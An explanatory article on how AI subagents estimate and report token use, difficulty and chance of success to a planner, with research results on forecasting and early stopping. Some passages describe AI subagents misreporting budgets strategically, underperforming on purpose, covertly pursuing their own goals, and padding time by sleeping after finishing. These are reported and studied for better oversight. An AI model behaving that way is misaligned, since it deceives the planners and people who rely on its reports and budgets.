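# Truthful self-reporting of compute and effort by AI subagents

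## What subagents report and what a planner does with it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. Given a task, it runs a search or a command, reads the result, and repeats until it stops. Engineers often split a large job among several agents. One agent, or an ordinary program, acts as the planner, often called an orchestrator or lead agent. It divides the job, assigns each part to a subagent and combines the results, relying on what the subagents report. Before starting, a subagent may estimate how much computing its part will take or how likely it is to succeed. When it finishes, it gives a work report describing what it did and found. Computing is usually measured in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, because providers bill for the tokens a model reads and writes.

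A subagent's report can differ from the facts, from what the subagent believes, or both. For a language model, a belief is roughly the answer it would give if nothing depended on that answer. A subagent that expects to need 100,000 tokens but uses 300,000 has made an error, while one that expects to need 100,000 but asks for 300,000 has misreported. The planner sees only a number, so it can't tell the two cases apart.

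Such teams can be very large. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes one lead agent and 999 helpers, all running an Anthropic model, that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Most teams are far smaller, and Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises many firms to use fewer subagents than they do, because in comparisons across several company deployments, a single agent frequently gave better results, often at lower cost. Subagents are still useful for work that splits into parallel parts or involves too much text for one agent to handle well.

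### Why the planner reads a summary

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a typical case that Anthropic documents in detail. The planner writes a message describing the part to be done. The subagent starts with that message, its own standing instructions and some facts about the project, but not the planner's conversation so far. It reads files and runs commands, then returns only a summary to the planner. Claude Code saves the full transcript in a separate file and by default deletes it after 30 days. Subagents can also hand work to subagents of their own, by default up to three layers down, so the summary the top planner reads may itself be based on other subagents' summaries.

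Subagents' reports are deliberately short because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the model's attention is divided among everything in it. OpenAI's *Subagents* calls it "context pollution" when logs and exploratory notes bury the useful information. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) gives an example from his own programming work. His planner had four subagents running and suggested checking on them. The status tool returned one subagent's entire raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, and a second check did the same. He paid for those tokens once, but the text stayed in the planner's context for every later step.

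Garg had found this out by asking the planner to criticise its own handling of the session. The planner ranked the status checks as more wasteful than all the duplicated reading by the four subagents. Garg had no token count for individual calls, so he accepts the transcript dumps and the running times as facts and treats the ranking as the planner's opinion. That seems the right way to read any agent's account of itself, though it takes some discipline because the account mixes facts with opinions.

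### The decisions that rest on a report

To choose a subagent for each part, the planner needs some idea of what each one can do. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) summarises one established method, the Contract Net protocol, in which a manager announces a task, contractors bid, the manager picks one, and the winner does the work and reports back. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol, agents advertise their own skills in files called "Agent Cards". In both cases, the information comes from the agents that stand to get the work.

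In *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2025) put a planner (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now several generations old) in charge of mixed teams of cheaper models in a simulated kitchen. The planner struggled when it had to work out each worker's ability during play. When the researchers gave it each model's rate of successful actions, the team completed markedly more orders per dollar, especially when some of the workers were weak. Those rates came from measured play, not from the workers' own reports, so the experiment shows how much good information about ability can help but leaves open whether self-reports can supply it.

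Designers have often made the second decision, how large a budget to grant, themselves instead of leaving it to the agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* explains that agents were poor at judging how much work a question deserved, and that early versions started 50 subagents for simple queries. Anthropic therefore wrote rules into the prompts: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. Some such limit was needed because multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. But two questions of the same type can require very different amounts of work, and the subagent working on a question is usually the first to find out how much it requires.

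The planner must also decide when to stop. In the same research system, the lead agent reads the findings and judges whether to send out more subagents. Anthropic saw agents continue after they already had enough results. Agents can also stop too early. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model sometimes ends its turn with work still to do, more often at low and medium effort settings. If it ends with a list of what remains, the planner has an accurate report of an unfinished job and can send the subagent back. Claude Code also marks the output as partial when a subagent reaches its turn limit. The surrounding program applies that mark, so it doesn't depend on what the subagent wrote.

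Whether a planner should accept a result depends heavily on the kind of work. Helpers in Martin's team submitted their proofs to an automatic grader that checked every step, so the lead did not have to take their word that the proofs were correct. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, use "verifiability" for how easily a result can be checked. They put open-ended research at the other extreme, where the planner needs either a subagent it can trust or checking that takes a lot of resources.

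A planner can compare reports with one another when no outside test exists. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, from the reports of four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped enough that it could identify the liar from contradictions. At higher rates of lying, the model Mythos 5 kept its accuracy on routes near 85%, while older Sonnet models fell to 62%.

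In a companion experiment that tested the opposite skill, four agents shared facts that favoured the wrong choice, and each also held private facts that favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models only 17% to 36%, although a single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time. These were groups of equals with no planner, but the lesson probably carries over to subagents that report to one. If only one subagent has the decisive bad news, it may not press the point, and the others may not listen.

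### A planner with a million tokens

Suppose a company wants to move its billing records to a new database. The planner has a budget of 1,000,000 tokens, four subtasks, and three subagents, A, B and C. It provisionally assigns the subtasks and asks each subagent for a token estimate and a stated confidence, which is the subagent's own estimate of its probability of success.

| Subtask | Subagent | Tokens requested | Stated confidence | What could check the result |
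|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the conversion script | A | 200,000 | 90% | An existing set of tests |
| Fix an occasional crash | B | 400,000 | 50% | Repeated runs, though a rare crash may stay away by luck |
| Search for security flaws | C | 350,000 | 80% | A second search; nothing proves that no flaw remains |
| Write a guide for staff | A | 100,000 | 95% | A reader's opinion |

The requests total 1,050,000 tokens, before the planner has set aside any for itself. It has to cut somewhere, so it would like to know which subagents requested more than they expect to need. If C did, the planner can trim C's grant without loss. If C requested only what it expects to need, the same cut may leave a flaw undiscovered, and C may still report that it found nothing serious.

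### What a planner can check, and when

The requests in the table are forecasts made before the work starts. During the work, the planner may get revised forecasts and statements of progress, and afterwards the work report. An error does the most harm at the start, because it distorts how the planner divides the whole million tokens. Halfway through, B has seen the crash and can judge it better, but by then perhaps 200,000 tokens have been used. At the end, the planner can only accept the result, reject it or allocate tokens for more work.

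The provider counts tokens for billing, so the planner can compare B's forecast of 400,000 tokens with what B actually used. But a subagent granted 400,000 tokens can make its forecast come true by using all of them. Some tasks, such as the conversion script, have a test for success, while others, such as the crash, have only a partial one.

Difficulty can't be measured directly. It can be inferred from how many agents fail at a task or how long they take, but both depend on which agents are trying. Effort is more confusing because the word also refers to a setting in Claude models, from low to max, that governs how much the model thinks and how many tokens it uses. Even if the planner knows the setting, it may not know whether C spent its tokens examining the code or rereading the same three files. The planner can check a log if C reports running a particular scan, but there is no specific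 entry to check if C reports that it searched thoroughly.

### Private information

Economists call it a principal–agent problem when one party (the principal) delegates a job to another (the agent) who may have different aims and who has private information, meaning information the principal cannot easily get. A standard example is a shop owner who hires a manager. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply the idea to AI teams in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, with the planner as the principal.

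They give three reasons why a subagent knows things the planner does not. It has read material that the planner has not. Its behaviour comes from many numerical parameters that nobody can easily interpret. And the planner usually can't see the reasoning behind its answer, so any explanation it offers may be a reconstruction after the fact. Some of this information exists before the work begins, such as how good C is at finding security flaws, and economists call the resulting problem adverse selection. Some of it concerns what C does once it has the job, such as how hard it searches for them, and economists call that problem moral hazard.

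Rauba and colleagues illustrate moral hazard with a gold mine whose owner cannot see whether the miner works hard. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one in three to two in three; otherwise the mine yields $500. On a fixed wage the miner gains nothing by working hard, so he shirks, the owner pays the minimum (zero, in this stylised case), and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for a $2,000 find is enough to make hard work worthwhile, and it raises expected profit to about $1,433. The owner still cannot see the effort, but he can pay for a visible result that effort makes more likely.

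The analogy with miners holds only if the subagent wants something. Miners dislike digging, but whether a subagent is in any sense better off with a larger budget depends on its training and instructions. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which models covertly pursued their own goals. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but note that models in controlled tests have underperformed on purpose. The subagent has private information either way, but if it has no competing aim, the planner's main problem is asking the right question.

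### Three causes of a false report

Suppose that C asked for 350,000 tokens and the security search really needed 200,000.

C's figure of 350,000 may have been a guess, made before it had opened the code. If so, more information would help, and the planner can let C use 10,000 tokens to explore the code before it answers, or show it how many tokens similar searches have used.

Perhaps training or prompts have left C with a habit of giving generous round figures, or of being optimistic about success, regardless of the task. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. If the habit is consistent, the planner can correct for it with arithmetic, or developers can try to train it away.

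Another possibility is that C gains from reporting the larger figure. If the planner rewards subagents by the number of flaws they find, a bigger budget helps C find more flaws and earn more reward. This would be strategic misreporting, and to stop it the planner has to change what C gains from the figure, through a reward that depends on accuracy or an audit (an independent check) with consequences.

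The wrong remedy can make things worse. Giving a strategic subagent better information only helps it exaggerate more precisely. Cutting every request from C by 40% works if C overstates its needs out of habit, but a strategic C will ask for 583,000 and still get its 350,000. Rewarding accuracy can't make a subagent report what it doesn't know, though it may lead it to admit how uncertain it is.

The pattern of errors gives some clue to their cause. Errors from ignorance often fall on both sides of the truth and shrink once the subagent has looked at the job. Errors from habit go in the same direction whether or not anything depends on the answer, while strategic errors change with the stakes. Habit and strategy are hard to tell apart in practice, because training that rewarded impressive reports can leave a habit that looks just like a motive.

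In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (mid-2025), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues judged that most of the risk to organisations came from agents that were not capable enough, and that deception was a smaller concern for the time being. They offered this view of the field without a count of cases, and models have become far more capable since. It still makes sense to rule out ignorance and habit first when a number looks odd, because they are easier to test.

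### Measuring stated confidence

Ignorance and habit affect a record of forecasts differently. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the tasks to which a calibrated agent gives 70% succeed. Discrimination is how well the estimates separate the tasks that succeed from those that fail, regardless of the estimates' average level. An agent can have either without the other. In the next example, two new subagents, D and E, forecast the same five tasks.

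| Task | Outcome | D's stated confidence | E's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 60% | 95% |
| 2 | Failure | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | Success | 60% | 95% |
| 4 | Success | 60% | 95% |
| 5 | Failure | 60% | 80% |

D is perfectly calibrated on this record, since it gave 60% each time and three of the five tasks succeeded. But because its figures are all the same, they cannot help a planner that has room for only three tasks decide which to choose. E is badly overconfident, with an average of 89%, yet a planner that picks the three tasks E rated highest gets three successes. A common measure of discrimination is the fraction of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher figure, with ties counting as half. Across the six pairs here, D scores 0.5, the same as guessing at random, and E scores 1.

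The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, puts a single number on a set of forecasts. For each task, take the stated probability p and the outcome o (1 for success, 0 for failure), square the difference, and average over the N tasks:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. D's score is (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) / 5 = 0.24, and E's is (3 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.8²) / 5 = 0.2575. D scores slightly better, although only E's forecasts help the planner choose.

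In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating successes from failures, plus a term that depends only on how often tasks succeed overall. For D that gives 0 − 0 + 0.24, and for E it gives 0.2575 − 0.24 + 0.24. E's whole loss comes from miscalibration, and the planner could correct for it by learning from experience that E's tasks fail when it reports "80%". The planner couldn't improve D's score this way, because D's reports contain no information about which tasks succeeded.

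Five tasks are far too few to judge or correct an agent's estimates in practice. An agent whose true success rate is 60% will succeed on exactly three of five tasks only about 35% of the time, so D's perfect calibration could easily be luck. Even with more data, the correction to E's figures works only as long as E keeps reporting the same way. Once E loses budget for reporting 80%, it has a reason to report 95%.

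## Asking for a compute estimate before and during the work

A planner can get a compute estimate for a subtask by asking the subagent that will do it. The subagent can look through the files before it answers, and the planner needs no extra software. The estimate's usefulness depends partly on how predictable the subtask's compute use is, and for coding agents a good deal of that use depends on chance.

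### Where the tokens go

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. These are real problems from open-source software projects, and each comes with tests that show whether a fix works. The models ranged from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5.2, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

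When a model ran the same problem four times, the longest run used about twice as many tokens as the shortest on average, and thirty times as many at the extreme. Runs differ because a model's output is partly random, so one run may open the right file immediately while another tries three wrong ones first. Problems also differed greatly from one another, and the one that used the most tokens used about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. Token use varied most from run to run on the problems that used the most tokens, so a planner's estimates are least certain for the largest jobs.

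Nearly all of these tokens are input. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the program around it resends the whole conversation each time, including every file the agent has opened and every test result. If an agent opens a 20,000-token file and then makes thirty more calls, the file adds 600,000 tokens to those calls in total. Bai and colleagues found that, largely for this reason, agentic coding used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning question. Providers steeply discount text they have recently processed (a "cache read"), but in the runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were still the largest item in every phase, in dollars as well as in tokens.

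Runs that cost more were not reliably more successful, so a high cost is not evidence of thorough work. When the researchers ranked each model's four runs on a problem by cost, success rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. Models also used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues think the likely reason is that models cannot reliably recognize when a problem is beyond them.

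A planner also cannot safely base an estimate on another model's token use. On the same problems, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. Human judgement of difficulty helps only a little. Of the problems that experts thought would take a developer under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

### One estimate at the start

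Bai and colleagues then asked each agent to predict its own token use. The agent could read the project and run its existing tests, but it had to deliver an estimate, broken down by phase and by input and output tokens, instead of a fix. The prompt included one example estimate written by a person. Each model made three predictions for each problem.

The researchers measured the correlation between predicted and actual use, which is 1 when the two rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The highest correlation was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions of its output tokens. For input tokens, which contribute far more to the total, the highest was Kimi-K2's 0.38. All eight models underestimated both kinds. The error was worst for input, where predictions stayed in a narrow range while actual use reached the millions. An agent would make this error if it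 counted each file only once, when it opened it.

The example in the prompt might have distorted the estimates, because agents could have copied its figure of about 1.27 million tokens, so the researchers repeated the test without it. Most models then failed to stick to estimating. The two that did, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, underestimated even more, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21. Including an example evidently helps, and one from the planner's own records would probably help more.

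Asking also uses tokens. GPT-5.2's predictions used less than 6% as many tokens as the job, and Sonnet 4.5's used 32%. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on predicting as on the job, and their predictions weren't the best. The four requests in the billing example total 1,050,000 tokens. If they were accurate, estimates at Sonnet 4.5's rate would use about 336,000 tokens before any coding began. Not all of that would be wasted, because a subagent that goes on to do the job can reuse some of what it has read.

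Agents err in the opposite direction when they estimate time. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that models from four families overestimated their own running times four- to sevenfold, predicting minutes for tasks that took seconds. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on tasks from 18 benchmarks and found that the models' forecasts were also mostly too high. One plausible explanation is that models learn from text that contains many human working times but little information about how often an agent re-reads its own context.

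These look like honest errors. Nothing in the experiments depended on the forecast, and an agent trying to get a larger budget would be unlikely to ask for too few tokens. A planner should correct time and token estimates separately, because raising both to allow for optimism would make the time estimates worse.

### A range at every turn

Even a well-informed agent can't know at the start how its run will go, but it can estimate a range for the compute it will need and revise that range as it works. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do this in *BAGEN*. They first recorded complete runs with no budget imposed. They then replayed each run, pausing at every turn except the last to tell the same model how much it had used so far and ask how much more it would need. The model could answer with a lower and an upper bound, or with "impossible" if it thought the run could no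 longer succeed within the budget. Asking during a replay kept the tokens used for estimating separate from those used for the task.

A range is easy to get right if it is wide enough, so the score rewards narrow ones. Suppose a run succeeds and actually needs R more tokens. A range from L to H that misses R scores zero, and one that contains it scores

max(0, 1 − (H − L)/R)

If 100,000 tokens remain, a range of 90,000 to 110,000 scores 0.8, while a range of 50,000 to 150,000 scores 0 even though it is also centered on the correct number.

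Lin and colleagues used four settings: SWE-bench, a search task (Search-R1), a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban) and a simulated warehouse business whose budgets were money, weeks and storage space. The table gives the hit rate, the percentage of checks during successful runs when the range contained the true figure.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search | Puzzle | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 23.1% | 46.4% | 35.9% |
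| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 36.5% | 45.1% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 20.7% | 8.8% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44.3% | 21.4% | 36.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.5% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

Only one of the twenty figures exceeds half. The prompt asked for the tightest range that would still cover the truth and set no target such as 90%, so the models did not miss a stated target. But ranges that usually miss are of little use to a planner. In all twenty combinations, the misses were more often too low than too high. The SWE-bench figures also come from an easier question than the one Bai and colleagues asked, because the token counts in the prompt left out re-read history, the largest part of a real bill.

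Models that were better at the work were not much better at estimating its compute. Opus answered the most search questions correctly, but Sonnet gave better ranges. The correlation between success and estimate quality was only about 0.35, so a planner that picks its strongest subagent for a job has no particular reason to trust that subagent's compute estimate.

More experience of the task did not reliably help either. On the puzzle, Gemini's judgement of whether it could still finish was much better over the whole run than on the first turn, while Qwen's on SWE-bench was worse. The bad news also came late. On runs that eventually failed, models still thought success possible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had gone. The "impossible" answers became common only in the last fifth of the run, when there was little left to save. (Training corrects this yes-or-no judgement more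 easily than it corrects the ranges.)

### Stopping a run early

Late warnings can still save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that if the planner had stopped every run at its first "impossible", it would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 had the smallest savings and the fewest false alarms, and GPT-5.2 Instant had the most of both.

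The false-alarm rates of 2.2% to 6.6% are per check, and a run can have many checks, so a sound run can be more likely to be stopped than these rates suggest. If each check carried an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a sound run with 20 checks would have a 33% chance of being stopped. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster in the same runs, so fewer sound runs are stopped, but the planner should still look at the share it loses.

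The warehouse also dominates the totals, with 545 of the 562 false alarms and the largest savings. The researchers had set its budgets and cash targets so that half of the cases were out of reach. SWE-bench is closer to ordinary delegated work, and its results are encouraging. None of the five models raised a false alarm at any of the 512 checks sampled for each. Stopping saved between 7% (Qwen) and 51% (Gemini) of the tokens in failed runs, though these figures come from only 18 to 40 failed runs per model.

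These savings don't include the cost of asking at every turn. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) included that cost in *StopLoss*, where other models watched coding agents and predicted which runs would fail. The best judge, Claude Opus 5, would have stopped 32% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failing runs on SWE-bench Verified while keeping 96% of the successful ones. But its judgements cost $127, more than finishing the stopped runs would have cost, and the cost per solved problem rose by 35%. A subagent that re-reads its own transcript at every turn could easily have the same problem.

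Liang and colleagues built a cheaper monitor from small models trained on finished runs labelled with their outcomes. It reads the last three steps of a run at intervals and costs about a fortieth of a cent per check. When GPT-5.6 Luna worked on SWE-bench Verified, the monitor stopped only 5% of failing runs, kept 99% of successful ones and cut the cost per solved problem by 4.5%. On a selection of more costly problems from SWE-bench Pro, it cut that cost by 24% but also stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded. That may suit someone with thousands of interchangeable problems, but when a planner needs one particular subtask done, paying more to get the result would often be better.

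Liang and colleagues also object that budget-based stopping, as in BAGEN, can cut off a run that would have succeeded with a few more tokens. This is a good objection when the planner can move tokens between subtasks, because a subtask that is impossible within its budget then calls for a different decision than one that is impossible at any budget. It would be better to ask separately whether the job can be done at all and how many more tokens it would take.

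An agent may be able to complete a task even when its current run is likely to fail. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a controller that stops runs likely to fail and tries again, keeping the edits made so far. Stopping saved 15% to 20% of all tokens with a target of losing no more than about 5% of successful runs. Restarting makes sense if the run went wrong by chance, but if the task is too hard for the model, the planner should give the task to another model. The planner can't distinguish these cases using a monitor that has only learned to recognise hard tasks. For that reason, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) proposes judging monitors by how well they separate successful from failed runs of the same task.

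Signs that an agent will fail may appear in its internal activations well before they appear in its behaviour. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that simple detectors reading these activations could predict failure from the first round of interaction. On two simulated tasks, stopping the runs they flagged cut generated tokens by 55% to 60% in the best cases while keeping 90% of successful runs. A planner that uses subagents from a commercial provider usually can't access their activations, so it would have to do without this signal or get the model to report it.

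### Forecasting from the record

The planner can also make its own forecast of compute use from logs of earlier runs. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) does this with decision trees, a standard statistical method that needs no language model. The forecast uses the task description, the tokens used so far, recent tool results, signs of failure and the items left on the agent's to-do list. Updating it after every call takes a total of about 33 milliseconds per run on SWE-bench Verified.

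The forecaster depends on an exact rule for the cost of re-reading. Take a stretch of work, A, that consists of n calls and starts with an input of L tokens. If each call did nothing but read that starting input, the stretch would cost n × L. Call its actual cost C, and the remainder b = C − n × L. Let g be the number of tokens by which the input has grown by the end. If a second stretch, B, follows, each of its calls must also read the text that A added, so for the two together:

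- n = n(A) + n(B)
- g = g(A) + g(B)
- b = b(A) + b(B) + n(B) × g(A)

The last term, n(B) × g(A), is the number of tokens re-read. In the earlier example, g(A) was the file's 20,000 tokens and n(B) was the thirty later calls, which gives 600,000 tokens. To forecast the total, TokenCast has to predict how many calls remain and how much text the agent will add.

A case from Ouyang and colleagues shows how much the number of calls can matter. An agent had to answer a question about a long document, and its first call read 129,714 tokens. It produced an answer at once, but could not save it because a file of that name already existed. Sorting this out and checking the files took the run to six calls, and the total came to

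6 × 129,714 + 9,181 = 787,465 tokens

Nearly 99% of the tokens came from the starting input, which was read six times. After a save failed, TokenCast raised its forecast from 526,000 to 835,000 tokens.

The researchers compared TokenCast with the agents' own predictions and with a crude alternative, the median token use of past runs by the same model on the same benchmark. The table gives the average error on SWE-bench Verified, in thousands of tokens, first for predictions of the total made before the work starts and then for predictions of the remainder made during the work.

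| Agent's model | Start: past median | Start: agent | Start: TokenCast | During: past median | During: agent | During: TokenCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 179 | 152 | 144 | 130 | 126 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 171 | 139 | 151 | 133 | 122 | 89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 193 | 164 | 158 | 151 | 132 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 232 | 195 | 213 | 177 | 158 | 106 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 284 | 221 | 192 | 198 | 173 | 124 |
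| Llama-3.2-3B | 302 | 265 | 272 | 218 | 214 | 152 |

Asking the agent for an estimate is worthwhile before the work starts. At that point, the agents' errors are 12% to 22% smaller than the past median's, and three of the six agents are more accurate than TokenCast. During the work, the agents' errors are only 2% to 13% smaller than the past median's, while TokenCast's are 30% to 54% smaller. The subagent's private information about compute use thus seems most valuable at the beginning, when it has looked at the files and the planner has not. Later, most of the useful evidence is in the log, and a simple program uses it better than the subagent does.

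The agents' ranges were also too narrow. The agents gave 5th and 95th percentiles, which should contain the actual figure 90% of the time. Their ranges contained it 53% of the time at the start and 77% during the work, compared with 82% and 91% for TokenCast. This comparison favours TokenCast because the researchers had used separate test runs to widen its ranges but left the agents' ranges as they were. At the start, TokenCast's ranges were about 750,000 tokens wide, roughly twice the width of the agents' ranges. A planner could widen a subagent's ranges in the same way if it recorded how often they missed the actual figure.

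TokenCast needs similar finished runs to learn from. In a new field with no such runs, its errors during the work were 47% larger than those in the agents' own estimates. After 10 tasks from that field, its errors were 9% smaller than the agents', and after 20 tasks they were 15% smaller. A sensible planner would therefore begin by asking its subagents for estimates, keep the logs, and switch to TokenCast once it had a dozen or so finished tasks.

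To test how useful better forecasts are, Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 runs under seven token caps. TokenCast stopped a run when the tokens already used plus its forecast of the rest exceeded the cap, so runs that were going to hit the cap ended sooner. This used 21% fewer tokens on average than the cap alone, and just as many runs reached their recorded end, though the replay did not measure whether they had solved the problem. The agents' own predictions worked badly for deciding when to stop. Asking for them used 166,000 tokens per run, almost as many as the 173,000 that an entire run used with TokenCast.

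One of the recorded runs also shows why a progress report can mislead a planner about the compute still needed. An agent was repairing a fault in a scientific software library. TokenCast forecast 195,000 tokens at the start, 282,000 after a check failed, and 252,000 once the agent had worked around the failure and its checks passed. The final total was 243,000. When the agent could truthfully have reported that the repair worked, it had yet to use 38% of the tokens, which went to inspecting the changes and preparing the submission.

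### Correcting an estimate from past jobs

A planner without a forecasting program can still do better than accept a subagent's figure as it stands. In the billing example, subagent A asked for 200,000 tokens to write the conversion script. Suppose the planner has records of 19 similar jobs and divides the tokens A actually used on each by the tokens it had estimated. In order of size, the ratios are:

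0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.1, 2.3, 2.6, 3.0, 4.5

The middle ratio is 1.4, so the planner corrects the estimate to 200,000 × 1.4 = 280,000 tokens. A is as likely to need more than this as less, so the planner also needs a reserve. If the new job resembles the old ones, its ratio is equally likely to fall into any of the 20 gaps below, between and above the 19 past ratios. It therefore has a 16 in 20, or 80%, chance of being no higher than the 16th ratio, which is 2.3. At that ratio the job would need 460,000 tokens, so the planner grants 280,000 and holds back another 180,000. To be 90% sure, it would have to use the 18th ratio, 3.0, and hold back 320,000 tokens, which is 140,000 more.

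For the whole project, the planner should use the average ratio, about 1.65, because a few jobs that use very many tokens pull the total up. If the other subagents had records like A's, the four requests, which total 1,050,000 tokens, would imply an expected use of about 1.7 million. The planner has only a million, so it should drop or shrink a subtask now. One shared reserve can be smaller than four separate ones, because large overruns on all four subtasks at once are unlikely unless they have a common cause.

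Multiplying every estimate by 1.4 corrects A's bias but does not improve its discrimination, because the correlation between the estimates and actual use stays the same. With a correlation of 0.39, a straight-line forecast based on the estimates accounts for only about 15% of the variance in actual use (0.39² ≈ 0.15).

Suppose that A's past estimates averaged 150,000 tokens with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 50,000, and that its actual use averaged 250,000 with a standard deviation of 120,000. The new estimate of 200,000 is one standard deviation above A's average. With a correlation of 0.39, the best straight-line forecast is only 0.39 standard deviations above the average actual use:

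250,000 + 0.39 × 120,000 ≈ 297,000 tokens

Using the average ratio would have given 330,000, because that method assumes token use rises in full proportion to the estimate. The better forecast is still typically off by about 110,000 tokens, compared with 120,000 if the planner had ignored A's estimate and used the past average. With 19 jobs the planner can't measure the correlation well, so the simple ratio is a reasonable start, but the planner should move its forecasts closer to the average of past jobs as the record grows.

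All of this assumes that past use reflects what the jobs needed, but a finding about time suggests that budgets can distort use. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set time, GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of that time in 63% of runs. In 14 of the 158 runs they could classify, it appeared to finish the task and then slept. If a subagent used up its token budget in a similar way, its ratios would be misleadingly close to 1. The planner can guard against this by taking ratios from jobs with generous limits that the subagent did not know about. It should also start a new record when it begins to reward or penalise estimates, because deliberate padding would change the ratios.

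## Asking how hard a task is and how likely it is to succeed

A planner needs to know how many tokens a success will take, as well as how many each attempt will use. For a batch of similar tasks, the average number of tokens per success is the number used per attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. If each attempt uses 100,000 tokens, a success takes about 130,000 tokens when 77% of attempts succeed and about 455,000 when 22% do.

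In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate how likely it was that work completed by the model Gemini 3 Pro was correct. The agents' average estimate was 77%, but 22% of the work was correct.

### Hard for whom?

A planner could ask each subagent how hard its task is, but the answer would need a scale and would depend on who is doing the task.

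Experts' ratings of how long a task would take a developer are a poor guide to how much work it takes an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.32 between these ratings and token use (it would be 1 if both put the tasks in the same order). Of the tasks rated at over an hour, 11.1% took fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

Difficulty also varies between models. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks. In the original comparison, every model solved 271 of them and no model solved 193. Each of the other 676 was too hard for some models but not for others.

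A subagent asked how long a task will take may even estimate a human's time instead of its own. In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Claude Fable 5 predicted that a skilled human professional would take about four times as long as it would, and GPT-5.6 Sol predicted about three times as long. If a subagent reports "two hours" without specifying whether it means its own time or a human's, the planner could easily be wrong by a factor of three or four.

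It is better to ask for a probability of success under stated conditions. In the billing example, the planner could ask B how many of ten attempts to fix the crash, with 400,000 tokens each, would produce a fix that passes 200 repeated runs. That question specifies the agent, the budget and the test, so the planner can later compare the answer with what happened.

The planner should also ask what the main obstacle is, because it may be able to remove it. In work by Kaddour and colleagues, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success on a task involving a web browser's dark mode. It named the biggest risk as getting the exact name of a setting right without an outside reference, and a planner could look that name up.

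### Estimates before, during and after the work

Research on whether models can predict their own success goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which tested whether models could tell which questions they would answer correctly. Later researchers extended the question from recalling facts, which a model either knows or doesn't, to tasks such as fixing a bug, which takes many steps and can go wrong at any of them.

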